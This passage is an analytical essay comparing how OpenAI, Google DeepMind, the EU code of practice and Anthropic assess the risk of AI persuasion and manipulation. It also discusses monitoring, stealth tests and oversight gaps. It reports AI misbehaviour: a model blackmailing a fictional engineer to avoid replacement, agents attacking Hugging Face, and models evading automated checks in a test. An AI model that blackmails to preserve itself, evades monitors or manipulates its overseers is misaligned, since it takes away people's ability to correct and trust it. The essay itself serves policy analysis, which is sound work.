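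Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new since about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria and that many persuasion risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It relies instead on rules against using its products for political manipulation and on investigations of misuse.

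OpenAI therefore gave one reason based on the size of the loss and another based on who should deal with it. It didn't go through each of its criteria, and several could support either decision. AI propaganda could count as a new harm, even though propaganda is old, because OpenAI's definition includes harms that AI makes possible on a larger scale or at a lower cost. Some changes in who holds power would be impossible to remedy. Severity is OpenAI's best argument, since no known case of AI manipulation comes near its definition of severe harm. But no known AI-assisted biological attack does either, and OpenAI still tracks that risk.

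A rule based on the size of a harm also ignores how likely it is. In a made-up example, an influence campaign has a 20% chance of causing $20 billion of damage, and an engineered virus has a 0.5% chance of causing $500 billion. The campaign has the larger expected loss, $4 billion compared with $2.5 billion, but only the virus is severe enough to be tracked under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI could reply that the framework is for the worst cases and that its other rules cover the rest.

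The framework still covers parts of the problem under other names. OpenAI still studies whether models can carry out long attacks on their own, including by tricking people, and whether they can undermine safeguards through deception. If a model has dangerous abilities in a tracked area and can undermine safeguards, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards would work anyway. This gives the company's own staff some protection, because human oversight is one of the safeguards OpenAI may rely on. But ailabwatch objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work.

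In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework again. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) covers monitoring, alignment and security, and doesn't mention persuasion. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new version of the framework since, so its 2025 decision still seems to stand.

OpenAI's new measures do make its staff harder to manipulate, though. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Under this rule, leaving staff unsure isn't enough for an agent to avoid a pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published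 in November, adds that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. During training, an agent should therefore have no way to contact an outsider such as the software maintainer in AISI's incident.

### Google adds a threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) announced its manipulation threshold in September 2025. In the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It covers people who talk to the model and addresses the risk that somebody will misuse the model against them.

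Google also sets a lower "alert threshold", which triggers a closer assessment and a response plan. Before publicly releasing a model that reaches the main threshold, Google has to add safeguards and write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. These requirements don't apply to internal use.

The framework explicitly weighs the harm from manipulation against the harm to innovation, but only in deciding how well Google should protect the model from theft. Google argues that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, so security measures that would greatly hinder innovation aren't justified. This argument is reasonable for propaganda, which rivals and journalists can expose. It is weaker when the model is an official's trusted adviser, because people can repair slow harm in time only if somebody notices it. The evidence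 that training the public to resist manipulation helps is also disputed.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) describes a test against the threshold with 610 people in Britain. Of these, 421 talked with a model instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use, while 189 read flashcards with common arguments. On most measures, the model changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the flashcards did. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor but was not significantly more effective. Google concluded that the results were not near the alert threshold, but in its account of the test it did not specify how large an effect would have been near it.

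A study of this size can miss effects that matter. Suppose 20% of the people who read the flashcards signed a petition. Even if the other 421 participants had all talked to the same model, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the model raised the true signing rate to about 30% or more. A model that won over an extra 3% of people could easily go unnoticed, although that would be enough to defeat a plan that fails when any one of 100 people yields.

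Google has continued to develop these tests. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that in the larger study by Akbulut and colleagues, success in one subject area didn't predict success in another. A model that passes a test about investments might therefore fail one about another subject. Google plans to study audio, video and AI agents, as well as conversations about deeply held beliefs. When Axios asked what the company was doing to limit the danger, a representative pointed to its tracking and new tests (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Tracking and testing help only if Google would change what it does after a worrying result.

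### The EU code

When OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk category, Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now treat it as an issue for society and regulators. That July, the EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must assess their most advanced models for four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code covers manipulation of both large populations and high-stakes decision-makers. A developer must reduce the risk of manipulation to an acceptable level before releasing a model, but the developer proposes what level is acceptable.

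OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the code and a Californian law, shows how much freedom this gives. OpenAI has put manipulation back on its list of risks and now defines severe harm much more broadly, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. A campaign that did $20 billion of damage would now qualify. But OpenAI sets out three tiers of danger for each of the other risks and none for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. In the break-even formula, this would mean that monitoring averts a larger share of the loss, but OpenAI does not estimate that share.

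OpenAI's definition of manipulation also focuses on elections, influence operations and public opinion. An AI adviser that turned one minister against a colleague would fit the code's definition better than OpenAI's. If an agent blackmailed an engineer, OpenAI would count it as loss of control, which includes acts that would be extortion if a person committed them. The higher tiers for that risk also include a model that can hide software flaws from expert reviewers. This is the closest these frameworks come to assessing how easily a model could fool the people who check its work.

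### Anthropic and the International AI Safety Report

In October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but left them out of its commitments, on the grounds that the ability was not yet understood well enough. That reason becomes weaker as experiments accumulate. Anthropic has also reported on manipulation in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 described a fictional scenario in which the model often blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. Because the engineer was fictional, the test measured the model's willingness to blackmail but could not show whether a real engineer would give in.

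Anthropic's decision to let a classifier approve most commands in its coding tool depended much more directly on an assumption about people, that they would probably not refuse a dangerous command. Its testers had seldom refused one, though nobody was trying to manipulate them.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which independent experts wrote for governments, makes no policy recommendations, so it sets no threshold. It found that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human writing in experiments, and that people have used AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely. It appeared in February 2026, before the experiments in which AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, so a government relying on it for an estimate should check the newer results.

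### Which error each rule leaves open

| Rule | Whose manipulability | Error it guards against | Error it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage rules and misuse investigations | Voters and the wider public | Overestimation, because OpenAI doesn't hold back a useful model for being persuasive | Underestimation, if misuse goes unnoticed or the model itself is the manipulator |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring | Staff who review alerts | Underestimation, because work stops if they are unsure | Overestimation, if false alarms often stop useful work |
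| Google's threshold | People who talk to a released model | Underestimation of large-scale misuse | Underestimation of how easily a model could sway Google's own staff |
| The EU code | Large populations and high-stakes decision-makers | Underestimation, because developers must at least assess the risk | Either, depending on what each developer considers acceptable |
| Anthropic's automated approvals | Users who supervise agents | Underestimation of how often they approve dangerous commands | Overestimation, if the users who read carefully would have caught something the classifier missed |

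Google's rules leave a gap around manipulation of its own staff. The manipulation threshold covers misuse of released models, while a separate threshold covers models that might escape human control, including inside the company. To reach the second, a model must be capable of stealth and understand its own situation. Google's tests include a simulated customer service job in which the model can work faster by breaking rules, as long as it evades occasional automated checks. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of the four stealth challenges and three of the 11 on situational awareness. A model that was poor at hiding but very good at persuading engineers could pass both sets of safety tests.

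None of these companies or public bodies has published a probability that the relevant people are easy to manipulate. Google considers how safeguards could hinder innovation, but the frameworks barely cover other side effects, such as lost trust or discarded human judgement. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a company chose its rule because it thinks people are hard to manipulate, the loss from manipulation would be small, or somebody else should prevent that loss.

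### Usage rules or capability thresholds

The case for OpenAI's approach is that persuasive ability can do harm or good depending on how people use it. A model that can talk someone out of a conspiracy theory can probably also talk someone into one, so a limit on the ability would remove both. A usage rule can forbid political manipulation and still allow health campaigns. It therefore has a smaller side harm than a limit on the ability, which gives it a lower break-even probability in the break-even formula.

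*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether new models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never did, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any persuasion request, without jailbreaking. Google, the company with a manipulation threshold, therefore had the model most willing to persuade. However, the test didn't measure whether anyone would have believed the models, and a model's refusal to promote terrorism is weak evidence of how it handles subtler requests.

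In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi argues that persuasion belongs in the framework and that including it was one of the first version's strengths. Usage rules have at least two weaknesses that support this view. They apply to customers, so they don't restrain a stolen model or one that manipulates people for its own ends. Their value also depends on how persuasive models are, which usage rules don't measure. Suppose that monitoring stops nine influence campaigns in ten. If new models make each campaign ten times as effective, the one that gets through will do as much damage as all ten would have done before, without monitoring. A company that tracks only misuse could miss this change until the damage was done.

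Companies can use both approaches. King notes that Google tests its safeguards on forbidden topics separately from its models' general ability to manipulate. Measuring that ability is also cheap, since paying 610 participants even a hypothetical $20 each would cost about $12,000, and testing alone doesn't stop anyone from making their own decisions. This is why thezvi's narrower complaint, that OpenAI didn't even keep persuasion as a research subject under the framework, is harder to answer than the complaint about thresholds. OpenAI says it still studies how persuasive its models are, but its framework no longer requires it to publish the results or decide in advance which result would stop a release.
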